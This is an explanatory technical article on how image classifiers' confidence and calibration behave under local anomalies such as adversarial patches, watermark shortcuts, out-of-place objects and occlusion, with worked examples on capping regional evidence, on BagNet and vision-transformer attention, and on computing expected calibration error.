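# Calibrated confidence and robustness to local anomalies in deep neural network classifiers

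## Confidence, calibration and local anomalies

A deep neural network classifier assigns an input, usually a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes and gives a probability for its answer. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A local anomaly is a small part of an input that does not fit the rest, whether an attacker put it there or it got there by accident. It can make the classifier choose the wrong class, even with a probability close to 100%. Research on whether the probabilities can be trusted has mostly been separate from research on whether the classifier still chooses the right class when an anomaly is present.

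In a well-known early demonstration, *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) took a photograph of a living room in which image software had correctly found a chair, a cup and some books. They pasted an elephant from another photograph into it at one position after another. At some positions the software missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. More surprisingly, the results also changed for objects that the elephant did not touch. The chair was relabelled a couch, and the cup and the books were no longer detected. To find out how common this was, the researchers slid pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. Under a fairly loose rule for matching old detections to new ones, the results for the original objects changed at 20.6% of positions. Many of these changes are unsurprising, because the pasted object often covered something.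 Where it covered nothing, the figure was 4.5% under the same rule and 22.4% under the strictest one.

The software was an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels every box. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, so the result does not automatically carry over to classifiers. Detectors also delete overlapping boxes in a clean-up step, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that losing one box may bring back another and set off further changes across the image. Classifiers have no such step, but another suggested cause, interference between features, applies to them too. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos described the danger as "every feature in every location interfering with every possible output". In one photograph, pixels outside a half-visible cat affected the label the detector gave it. The detector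 first labelled the cat a zebra, and blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change that. When the non-cat pixels inside the box were blanked as well, the label became "cat". When the area outside the box was then filled with random noise, the label became "dog".

Newer vision models still have the weakness found in the detectors of 2018. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five families of these models on ordinary photographs of objects in common and uncommon combinations. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower for the uncommon combinations. The researchers also generated scenes combining objects that never appear together in a standard training set. People correctly named the main object 98.3% of the time when it appeared alone and 97.3% of the time in these scenes. The accuracy of a classifier built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model,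 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. These figures measure only correctness, not whether the predicted probabilities also fell.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first class is

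p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Suppose a classifier must label a photograph of a banana as banana, toaster or mug. The table gives invented logits for the plain photograph and for the same scene with a sticker beside the banana.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logit with sticker | exp(logit) with sticker | Probability with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% | 4 | 54.6 | 1.8% |
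| Toaster | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% | 8 | 2,981.0 | 98.2% |
| Mug | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03% |

Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, which is the largest of the three probabilities. It is 93.6% for the plain photograph and 98.2% with the sticker. The sticker leaves the banana's logit unchanged but adds seven to a rival class's logit, which multiplies that class's exponential by about 1,100.

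Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its output depends only on the differences between them. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so a classifier can have very low scores for every class and still produce a confidence of 93.6%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, and they don't include one for "none of these" unless the designer adds a class for it.

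### When confidence means what it seems to mean

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a prediction made with 93.6% confidence has a 93.6% chance of being right. A classifier whose confidence does match its chance of being right is called calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct, for every p between 0 and 1. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be right. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of "70% chance of rain".

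Accuracy and calibration can come apart in either direction. Take a classifier that labels 1,000 photographs, gets 900 right, and attaches a confidence of 99% to every one. It is accurate, but someone who relies on the 99% will plan for ten errors and get a hundred. A second classifier gets only 600 right and attaches 60% each time. It is much the worse classifier and it is perfectly calibrated. (A coin toss between two equally common classes, announced at 50%, is calibrated too.)

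Guo and colleagues found the same split in real networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, an old five-layer design, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Overconfidence became the standard complaint about deep networks, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that several newer designs are right more often than their confidence implies on ordinary test images. In its tests, the newer ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038. Anyone building a classifier should therefore check whether it is overconfident or underconfident before correcting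 it.

Calibration is useful when a person or system acts on a classifier's confidence. Guo and colleagues mention a diagnostic network that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the human monitor, who needs to know when to override the machine.

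Good calibration is weak protection against a local anomaly, because calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions at 99% confidence and 100 of them are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. If exactly 100 of the photographs carried a sticker, and those were the 100 errors, the classifier is still perfectly calibrated even though it fails on every stickered photograph. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) offers some evidence that calibrated classifiers can make systematic confident mistakes in practice. The researchers recalibrated all their classifiers on held-out data before looking for such mistakes, to rule out poor calibration as the cause, and still found them. A calibration result on ordinary images is therefore not evidence of resistance to local anomalies. Resistance to anomalies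 doesn't guarantee calibration either, since a classifier that keeps the right label under every sticker may still attach the wrong probability to it.

### Four kinds of local anomaly

An adversarial patch is a bounded region whose pixels an attacker has chosen to force a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made one by repeatedly pasting a candidate pattern into random photographs, at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting its pixels each time to raise the probability of "toaster". Because the pattern had to work everywhere, the attacker didn't need to know the scene in advance. A network called VGG16 classified a photograph of a real banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they printed the patch as a sticker and put it on the table, the network classified the photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of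 a toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked far less well. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still ranks patches among the stealthiest and most realistic attacks, though "stealthy" overstates how well a garish sticker in plain view is hidden. Brown and colleagues argue more convincingly that many systems run with no person checking each input, and that a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art.

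A stray feature is a local detail that is unrelated to the true class but happened to accompany it in the training data, without any attacker putting it there. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two familiar cases. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific markers because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) studied watermarks in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research. They stamped random seven-character strings onto 998 photographs and checked which class scores changed in 20 networks. Latin letters affected the scores of classes where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket", while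 Chinese characters affected "carton", "monitor", "broom" and "apron", where text is not expected. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the Chinese characters.

Stray features are hard to find because they often help the classifier on ordinary test images. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and carry the same tags, so clean accuracy looks fine until the classifier is used at a new hospital. Training without labels does not remove the problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that reliance on stray features is also widespread in the unlabelled pretraining behind many current classifiers. An attacker can also exploit a stray feature by typing it onto a picture, so there is no sharp line between stray features and adversarial patches.

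Out-of-place objects are real things in the wrong surroundings. In the fullest test of how they affect classifiers, *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the main object from 1,137 photographs, pasted other objects into the empty scenes, and ran 35 models on the results. Accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the worst-matched pairings of object and scene than for the best-matched. Given only the background, six representative models still named the erased object's class 13.3% of the time.

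In the test of Bersch and colleagues, the pasted object is the right answer and the background is the distraction, whereas in the living room the pasted elephant was the distraction and the software had to keep identifying the furniture correctly. A classifier that discounted whatever did not fit its surroundings would cope better with the elephant but worse with a cow on a beach. Global evidence, meaning the combined evidence about the class from the rest of the input, should therefore influence the classification but not rule out a class on its own.

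The remaining kind of local anomaly is a hidden or damaged region, such as the part of a car behind a lamp post or a scratch across film, which removes information without adding anything false. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) tested classifiers on both real and artificial occlusion and found Vision Transformers only modestly less accurate than people. How much occlusion a model can tolerate depends on the task. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) measured how accurately a model estimated which way an object faced as a black rectangle hid more of the object's bounding box. Accuracy slipped from 79.8% with nothing hidden to 74.8% with about 40% hidden, then dropped to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. Because the model was not classifying objects, the pattern of a slow decline followed by a steep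 one is more useful here than the exact values.

All four kinds differ from changes spread thinly over the whole image. The classic adversarial example alters every pixel by an amount too small to see, and fog, blur and camera noise also affect the whole picture. A local anomaly can change the pixels inside its region by any amount but leaves the rest of the image untouched. A square covering 2% of a standard 224-by-224-pixel image is about 32 pixels on a side. The other 98% is unchanged, so the evidence for the right answer is usually still there for a defence to use. This difference also means that results for one sort of change do not transfer to the other. Brown and colleagues warned that defences against small changes to every pixel may do nothing against a patch. The same caution applies to calibration. When Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of whole-image corruption, the calibration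 error of the newer networks fell as the corruption got worse, because these networks were underconfident and their accuracy dropped towards their confidence. A sticker should not be expected to reduce calibration error in this way.

### What a classifier should do about one

A classifier can respond acceptably to a local anomaly by keeping the right label at its usual confidence, keeping the right label with lower confidence, or abstaining, which means returning no label or passing the input to a person. The best response depends on how much evidence the anomaly leaves. A sticker beside a fully visible banana gives the classifier no reason to lower its confidence. If half the object is hidden, and the classifier is right about 70% of objects hidden to that extent, it should give 70% confidence. When almost nothing of the object shows, or when a real toaster stands next to the banana and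 the system allows only one label, it may be best to pass the image to a person.

The failure to prevent is a wrong label given with high confidence. A rule that refers every prediction below, say, 80% confidence to a person will catch a wrong label at 40%. But VGG16 gave the correct label "banana" 97% confidence and the wrong label "toaster" 99%, so any threshold high enough to reject the wrong label would also have rejected the correct one.

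## How much one region should count, and why it often counts for more

In the hypothetical banana example, a sticker added seven to the toaster logit and reversed the answer. If we make our assumptions explicit, we can use probability theory to work out how much the sticker should have added. Ordinary trained networks depart from that amount for several reasons, some related to their architecture and some to their training data.

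### Evidence as a sum

As an example, we divide a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of 49 regions and allow only two classes, banana and toaster. The odds of banana are its probability divided by the probability of toaster, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log-odds are positive when banana is more likely, negative when toaster is more likely, and zero when the two are equally likely. For a softmax classifier, the log-odds between two classes are the difference between their logits, because the shared denominator cancels.

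Let xᵢ stand for the contents of region i, and P(xᵢ | banana) for the probability of those contents in a photograph of a banana. If the regions are independent of one another given the class, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds = log [P(banana) / P(toaster)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | banana) / P(xᵢ | toaster)].

The first term reflects how common the two classes are in general, and is zero here because we assume they are equally common. Every other term is the contribution of one region. If a region's contents appear five times as often in banana photographs as in toaster photographs, that region contributes log 5, or about 1.6.

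Now suppose 48 of the regions contribute +0.2 each. This is weak evidence for banana, because each region's contents are 1.22 times as probable with a banana as with a toaster. The remaining region holds a sticker and contributes −15. The total is 9.6 − 15 = −5.4, so the classifier gives toaster a probability of 99.55%, even though 48 of the 49 regions favour banana.

The addition is correct, but the −15 is suspect. It means that the sticker's contents are about 3.3 million times as probable in a photograph of a toaster as in one of a banana. That could be true of clean photographs of the two objects and still be useless for photographs that may contain stickers, because the formula ignores the possibility that something other than a toaster produced the toaster-like pattern.

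### A limit on each contribution

To make room for other causes, suppose that each region is anomalous with a small probability ε, and that the contents of an anomalous region follow a distribution Q that is the same whatever the class. The region's contribution becomes

log { [(1 − ε) P(xᵢ | banana) + ε Q(xᵢ)] / [(1 − ε) P(xᵢ | toaster) + ε Q(xᵢ)] }.

The term εQ(xᵢ) now stands both above and below the line. However improbable the contents are in a photograph of a banana, the top of the fraction cannot fall below εQ(xᵢ). Setting P(xᵢ | banana) to zero gives the most that region i can count against banana:

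log { 1 + [(1 − ε) / ε] × [P(xᵢ | toaster) / Q(xᵢ)] }.

If ε = 0.01 and the sticker's contents are as probable under Q as in a photograph of a toaster, the limit is log (1 + 99) = log 100, or about 4.6. The sticker then contributes −4.6 instead of −15, which raises the total to about +4.9 and gives banana a probability of 99.3%. Under the same assumption about Q, the contribution of each ordinary region falls only from 0.200 to 0.198.

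The limit depends on Q as well as on ε. It rises to 6.9 if the contents are ten times as probable in a toaster photograph as under Q, and falls to 2.4 if they are a tenth as probable. If the designer's Q gives printed toasters almost no probability, the limit provides almost no protection against them.

An older line of work avoids having to specify Q. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, considered a statistical test that multiplies the likelihood ratios of many observations, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A single ratio close to zero or infinity can dominate the product. Huber therefore chose a lower and an upper limit in advance and replaced any ratio outside them with the nearer limit. He proved that this censored test is minimax robust, meaning that it has the best worst-case performance when the true distribution may lie anywhere in a certain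 neighbourhood of the idealised one. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) describes one such neighbourhood, called contamination, in which a small fraction of the observations may come from any distribution. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends the idea to tests that process data as it arrives.

Huber's theorem supports a cap as protection against anomalies, but it concerns the errors of a test between two hypotheses. It doesn't establish that a probability computed from the capped sum is calibrated. The formula with ε and Q would give calibrated probabilities, but only if both are correct and the regions are independent. Some image classifiers use one of these two approaches. Clipped BagNet limits the local scores, while compositional networks explain hidden parts of an object separately.

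### Counting the same evidence twice

Neighbouring regions of a photograph are rarely independent. One stretch of yellow peel can fill several regions, and the fourth adds little evidence to the first. Suppose that the 48 ordinary regions consist of 12 groups of four identical regions. The true support for banana is then 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 instead of 9.6. A sticker capped at −4.6 brings the total to −2.2, and toaster wins with a probability of about 90%.

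The cap works as intended here. Toaster is the more probable answer because there is so little genuine support for banana and anomalies occur in only one region in a hundred. A classifier that treats the copies as separate evidence will report banana at 99.3% when the assumptions justify about 10%. Raising ε to about one region in eight would change the answer back to banana, but a cap that tight would weaken every informative detail in every other photograph.

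Copying can also inflate the anomaly's effect. Suppose the sticker covers four regions, leaving 45 ordinary ones that are independent again. If the classifier caps each of the four separately, they can contribute −18.4 in total. This treats them as separate accidents, each with odds of one in a hundred, even though one sticker caused them all. If the classifier instead treats the sticker as a single event, as probable as one anomalous region was before, the limit on their combined contribution returns to 4.6. The table gives the totals for all these cases, ignoring the tiny changes in the ordinary regions.

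| Case | Support for banana | Sticker's contribution | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent regions, no cap | 9.6 | −15 | −5.4 | Toaster, 99.55% |
| Independent regions, cap of 4.6 | 9.6 | −4.6 | +5.0 | Banana, 99.3% |
| Regions copied in fours, cap of 4.6 | 2.4 | −4.6 | −2.2 | Toaster, 90% |
| Sticker over four regions, each capped | 9.0 | −18.4 | −9.4 | Toaster, 99.99% |
| Sticker over four regions, capped as one | 9.0 | −4.6 | +4.4 | Banana, 98.8% |

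Training can correct for copying on familiar photographs. If peel always appears four times, a network can fit the training labels by giving each copy 0.05 instead of 0.2. This correction assumes the usual number of copies, so it will be wrong for a picture that contains a feature unusually often.

### When one detail should decide

Sometimes one small detail should decide the classification. A lesion may occupy a tiny part of a scan, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A cap on every region's influence seems likely to make a classifier ignore the lesion a doctor needs to know about.

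The objection is partly right for the lesion. Most of a scan looks much the same with or without a small lesion, so the other regions contribute roughly nothing. A capped contribution of 4.6 is then enough to give 99% if disease and health are equally common beforehand, but they seldom are. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, the sum starts at −4.6, and the capped lesion only brings it back to about zero, or 50%. The cap discards real evidence here, because an uncapped contribution of 15 would have raised the probability above 99.99%.

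How much evidence a classifier should discard depends on how often something other than disease looks like a lesion. If that happens in one region out of 10,000, the same calculation gives a limit of 9.2 and a final probability of about 99%. A hospital that knows its scanner may well be able to justify such a figure, but not if anyone had a motive to tamper with the scans. Huber noted that the discordant minority of observations "might be a prime source of information", but he meant for improving the statistical model, not for deciding a single case.

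A sum over regions is the wrong model when one part of the input changes the meaning of another. In "the film was not good", the word "not" reverses the contribution of "good", so no fixed value for "not", capped or uncapped, is right. Similarly, in images, a diagonal bar can turn a speed-limit sign into one that ends the limit. The argument for a cap is strongest when many parts of the input give separate evidence about the class, as in most photographs of everyday objects.

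### A network that adds up small regions

BagNet, a real image classifier, computes its answer in nearly this way, so we can see what each region contributes. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it by altering ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, then over the results of earlier filters, so each later feature depends on a wider area. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which limited the receptive field of each final feature to a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, depending on the version. BagNet computes a score for every class from each square, averages the scores over all positions and applies softmax to the averages.

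Nothing in BagNet can check whether the squares fit together. It does surprisingly well all the same. With 33-pixel squares, the right class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the landmark network of 2012. (BagNet is slower than its parent, at about 155 images a second against 570 for ResNet-50.)

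Brendel and Bethge looked for the squares that contributed the highest score to each class. For the tench, a fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold a tench up for photographs. Lettering gave high scores for "book jacket", even on T-shirts and websites. Both BagNet and the ordinary network VGG16 classified a photograph of a miniskirt with lettering on it as "book jacket". In another photograph, the edges of sliced cucumber led both networks to classify a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple.

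One extreme square can reverse the answer as easily when the scores are averaged as when they are summed. Dividing by the number of positions shrinks all the contributions equally, so the class with the largest sum also has the largest average. Training can also enlarge the scores to make up for the division.

BagNet also makes double counting easy to see, because its squares overlap and the same rim or spoke can appear in several of them. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of only five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. This follows from the design, without an experiment, because more wheels raise the score and the missing frame and saddle do not count against "bike".

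Brendel and Bethge tested how closely other networks resemble BagNet. They replaced spaced-out squares covering about a quarter of a picture with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and measured the change in a class score. If the regions contribute separately, the individual changes should add up to the joint change. For VGG16 they nearly did, with few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions. In another test, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures that preserved local detail but destroyed the overall layout. VGG16's accuracy dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%, whereas people found the task much harder. A sum over regions is therefore a good approximation for VGG16 and a rougher one for the deeper networks. These tests did not measure calibration.

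### Wide receptive fields and unlimited features

BagNet confines a sticker's direct influence to the squares that overlap it. In an unmodified ResNet-50, a final feature can depend on an area 483 pixels on a side (its receptive field), which is larger than the usual 224-pixel picture. A sticker anywhere in the picture therefore lies inside the receptive field of most features. It affects some features more than others, because each feature depends far more on the centre of its field than on the edges.

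In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by attacking ResNet-50 with patches that covered 3% of the pixels. They extracted a separate prediction from each position just before the network averaged them. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the patch raised the proportion of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%. More than two-fifths of the local predictions were still right, but the final answer was wrong for 99.1% of the pictures.

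The patches could change the final prediction because they tended to produce extremely large local scores for the wrong class, and averaging carries those scores into the final logits. On the full ImageNet task, 59.9% of local predictions were wrong without a patch, which is consistent with many regions each carrying little evidence. With the patch, 84.4% of local predictions and 99.9% of final predictions were wrong.

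Shrinking the receptive fields would limit how many features a patch can corrupt, but each corrupted feature could still have an enormous value. Capping the values alone would still let a patch corrupt nearly all the features. PatchGuard, the defence these measurements motivated, therefore combines small receptive fields with a safer form of aggregation. The measurements concern robustness to a deliberate attack, so they do not establish how often an accidental anomaly produces such extreme scores.

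### Confidence far from the training data

Large scores are also a problem for confidence, with or without a sticker. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs, convolutions and pooling steps is piecewise affine, which means that the input space divides into finitely many cells, and within each cell every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, because of this structure, softmax can assign high confidence to inputs far from the training data.

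Multiplying all of an input's values by an increasing number α moves the input outwards along a straight line. The cells are convex, so the line cannot return to a cell it has left, and since there are finitely many cells, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 100%. If two classes have logits 0.5α and 0.3α, for example, confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The theorem covers almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no cell gives two classes identical weights.

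Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore ran an experiment to find the smallest scaling factor α at which random noise received 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then clipped the scaled values to the allowed range. Across four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

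Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by the same number, does not remove the problem. The leading class's advantage grows more slowly, so the input must move further out before confidence reaches a given level, but confidence still approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores fade as an input gets further from the training examples. Far enough away, these networks instead give every class nearly the same probability.

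These results concern confidence on whole inputs that are unfamiliar. A sticker changes only part of an image and keeps pixel values within the legal range, so the theorem does not prove that stickers will work. It does show that standard ReLU classifiers lack a counterpart of εQ, the term that lets an "anomaly" explanation take over when the input fits none of the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that plays a similar role. It proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the data, and that in ReLU networks the extra class comes to dominate them. This guarantee also applies to whole inputs, not to single regions.

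### Attention to a single token

Vision transformers instead combine regions through a step called attention. A typical one cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 squares, called tokens, each 16 pixels on a side. From every token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies its query by every key, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights.

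If all 196 scores are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one token's score by 5 increases its weight to 43%, and raising it by 10 increases its weight to 99%. In a plain sum, an anomalous region adds its own contribution and leaves the others unchanged. With attention, it can also reduce the weights of the other regions, so their evidence almost vanishes from the average. Limiting each weight to 1 doesn't prevent this, because the weights of all the tokens add up to 1. The damage in any one step is not total, however, because a transformer adds the average to what the token already contained.

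*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token can attract the attention of nearly all the others. Queries can form one cluster and keys another, some distance away. Moving a single key towards the queries then makes it the best match for most of them. In simulations, a smaller change to the token was enough when the network's weights were larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the average of the inputs was further from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, one such transformer, the combined query and key weights can stretch an input by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. Patches designed to exploit this covered 0.5% of the picture and reduced the accuracy of some transformers to as little as 0%.

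Attention is a weakness against some kinds of local anomaly, but not all. In the best-controlled comparison, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained the transformer DeiT-small and a ResNet-50 of similar size with the same settings. They then changed some of the 196 squares in pictures that both networks had classified correctly, using either natural corruptions such as noise and blur or adversarial patterns. The table gives the percentage of these changed pictures that each network got wrong.

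| Squares changed | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160, natural corruption | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer, DeiT, coped better than the ResNets with naturally corrupted patches but was much worse at resisting adversarial ones. Maps of its attention suggest that the same mechanism explains both results. DeiT gave little weight to corrupted patches, but an adversarial patch drew some attention away from the object. Most of the attention often stayed on the object, so a patch can change the answer without capturing all of it. The patch's position made little difference for DeiT, whereas attacks on the ResNets worked best near the centre of the picture.

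These attacks relied on lining up the adversarial squares exactly with the transformer's tokens. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that a shift of a single pixel could sharply reduce their success. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a real object cannot count on such alignment, so the figures for one square out of 196 are best read as what an attacker with full control of the pixels can do.

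Patches can also fool more recent transformers, but there is less evidence about small patches. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapted four pretrained models to decide whether a picture contained a person, then added patches that imitated creased fabric. The patches made the models miss the person in 40.0% to 99.97% of cases, including 65.2% for a DINOv3 model. However, the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture. A patch of that size can hide much of a person, so some of the failures may have occurred because the person was hidden, not because the patch misdirected the model's attention.

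### Texture, local shape and shortcuts

Architecture determines how a network combines evidence, but the network learns what to use as evidence during training. For some years the standard account was that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. This account came from a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. People usually classified these images by outline, while the networks often classified them by texture.

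Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account, partly because the hybrid pictures repeated the texture everywhere, background included, but contained only one copy of the outline. A convolutional network pools evidence over positions, so the repetition gave texture more weight. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. With a 6-by-6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. They concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts rather than the outline of the whole object. A better training recipe raised the 28% to 62%, so the weakness is not inherent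 in the architecture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the comparison was unfair because shuffling might destroy more information than smoothing does. They used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to measure how much each alteration reduced the separation between classes, then compared alterations that reduced it by similar amounts. All five convolutional networks in the test then lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorted shapes, which again suggests that they rely more on texture. But they also replaced the shuffled tiles with a smooth warping of the picture, arguing that shuffling creates false edges, so the two studies differ in how they disrupted shape as well as in how they matched the damage. The original test with hybrid pictures also has problems with newer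 models. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that it failed to reveal a clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, although other evidence suggests that these models rely on shape.

It is still unclear whether texture or local shape matters more, but a sticker can carry either one. The more useful result for resistance to local anomalies is that ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after Burgert and colleagues shuffled the large image tiles. The network made little use of the object's overall arrangement, which is the kind of evidence that is hardest to fake with a small anomaly.

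Reliance on stray features, such as the fingers around a tench, is called shortcut learning. Training encourages it because these features help predict the labels of the training photographs. Stickers and out-of-place objects are rare in most training sets, so ε is close to zero in the data and nothing in training pushes the network to cap the influence of any one region.

The problem would remain if the cap were estimated from the same photographs. Suppose a copyright tag appears in 20% of the horse pictures in a training set, and the anomaly distribution Q, fitted to the rest of the data, gives the tag a probability of one in 10,000. With ε = 0.01, the formula allows the tag to contribute up to 12.2 towards "horse", because the data make the tag look like a property of horses and not an anomaly. A limit chosen in advance, as Huber proposed, would hold the tag to 4.6 or whatever figure the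 designer picked, but the tag could still outweigh a horse that is mostly hidden.

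## Choosing measures of calibration and uncertainty

A designer who limits the influence of single regions needs to know whether this has made the classifier's confidence more trustworthy. Researchers usually check this with the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is not enough on its own, because a calibrated classifier can still be confidently wrong about anomalous inputs, such as the stickered photographs in the first section.

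### ECE on ten predictions

To calculate ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Here bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, acc(b) is the share of those n_b that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The table applies the formula to ten invented predictions, using ten equal-width bins, seven of which are empty.

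| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.55 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.565 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.71, 0.73, 0.78 | 0.740 | 1.00 | 0.260 | 0.078 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 (wrong), 0.99 | 0.950 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.166. The classifier is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two, but the formula ignores the direction of each gap. A reliability diagram shows the direction because it plots accuracy against confidence for each bin.

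### Bins, small samples and neglected classes

ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. With four equal bins between 0 and 1, the same ten predictions give an ECE of 0.096. With two, they all fall in the upper bin, where the average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 80%. ECE drops to 0.010 because overconfident and underconfident predictions in that bin cancel out.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. Two inputs are equally common, and one always belongs to class 0 and the other to class 1. A predictor that gives both a 50% probability of class 1 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 49.9% to the first and 50.1% to the second, the exact ECE, which treats every distinct probability separately, jumps from 0 to 0.499. The binned ECE is 0 if the number of bins is odd and about 0.5 if it is even. Błasiok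 and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which, in practice, changing the number of bins could change which of two models seemed better calibrated.

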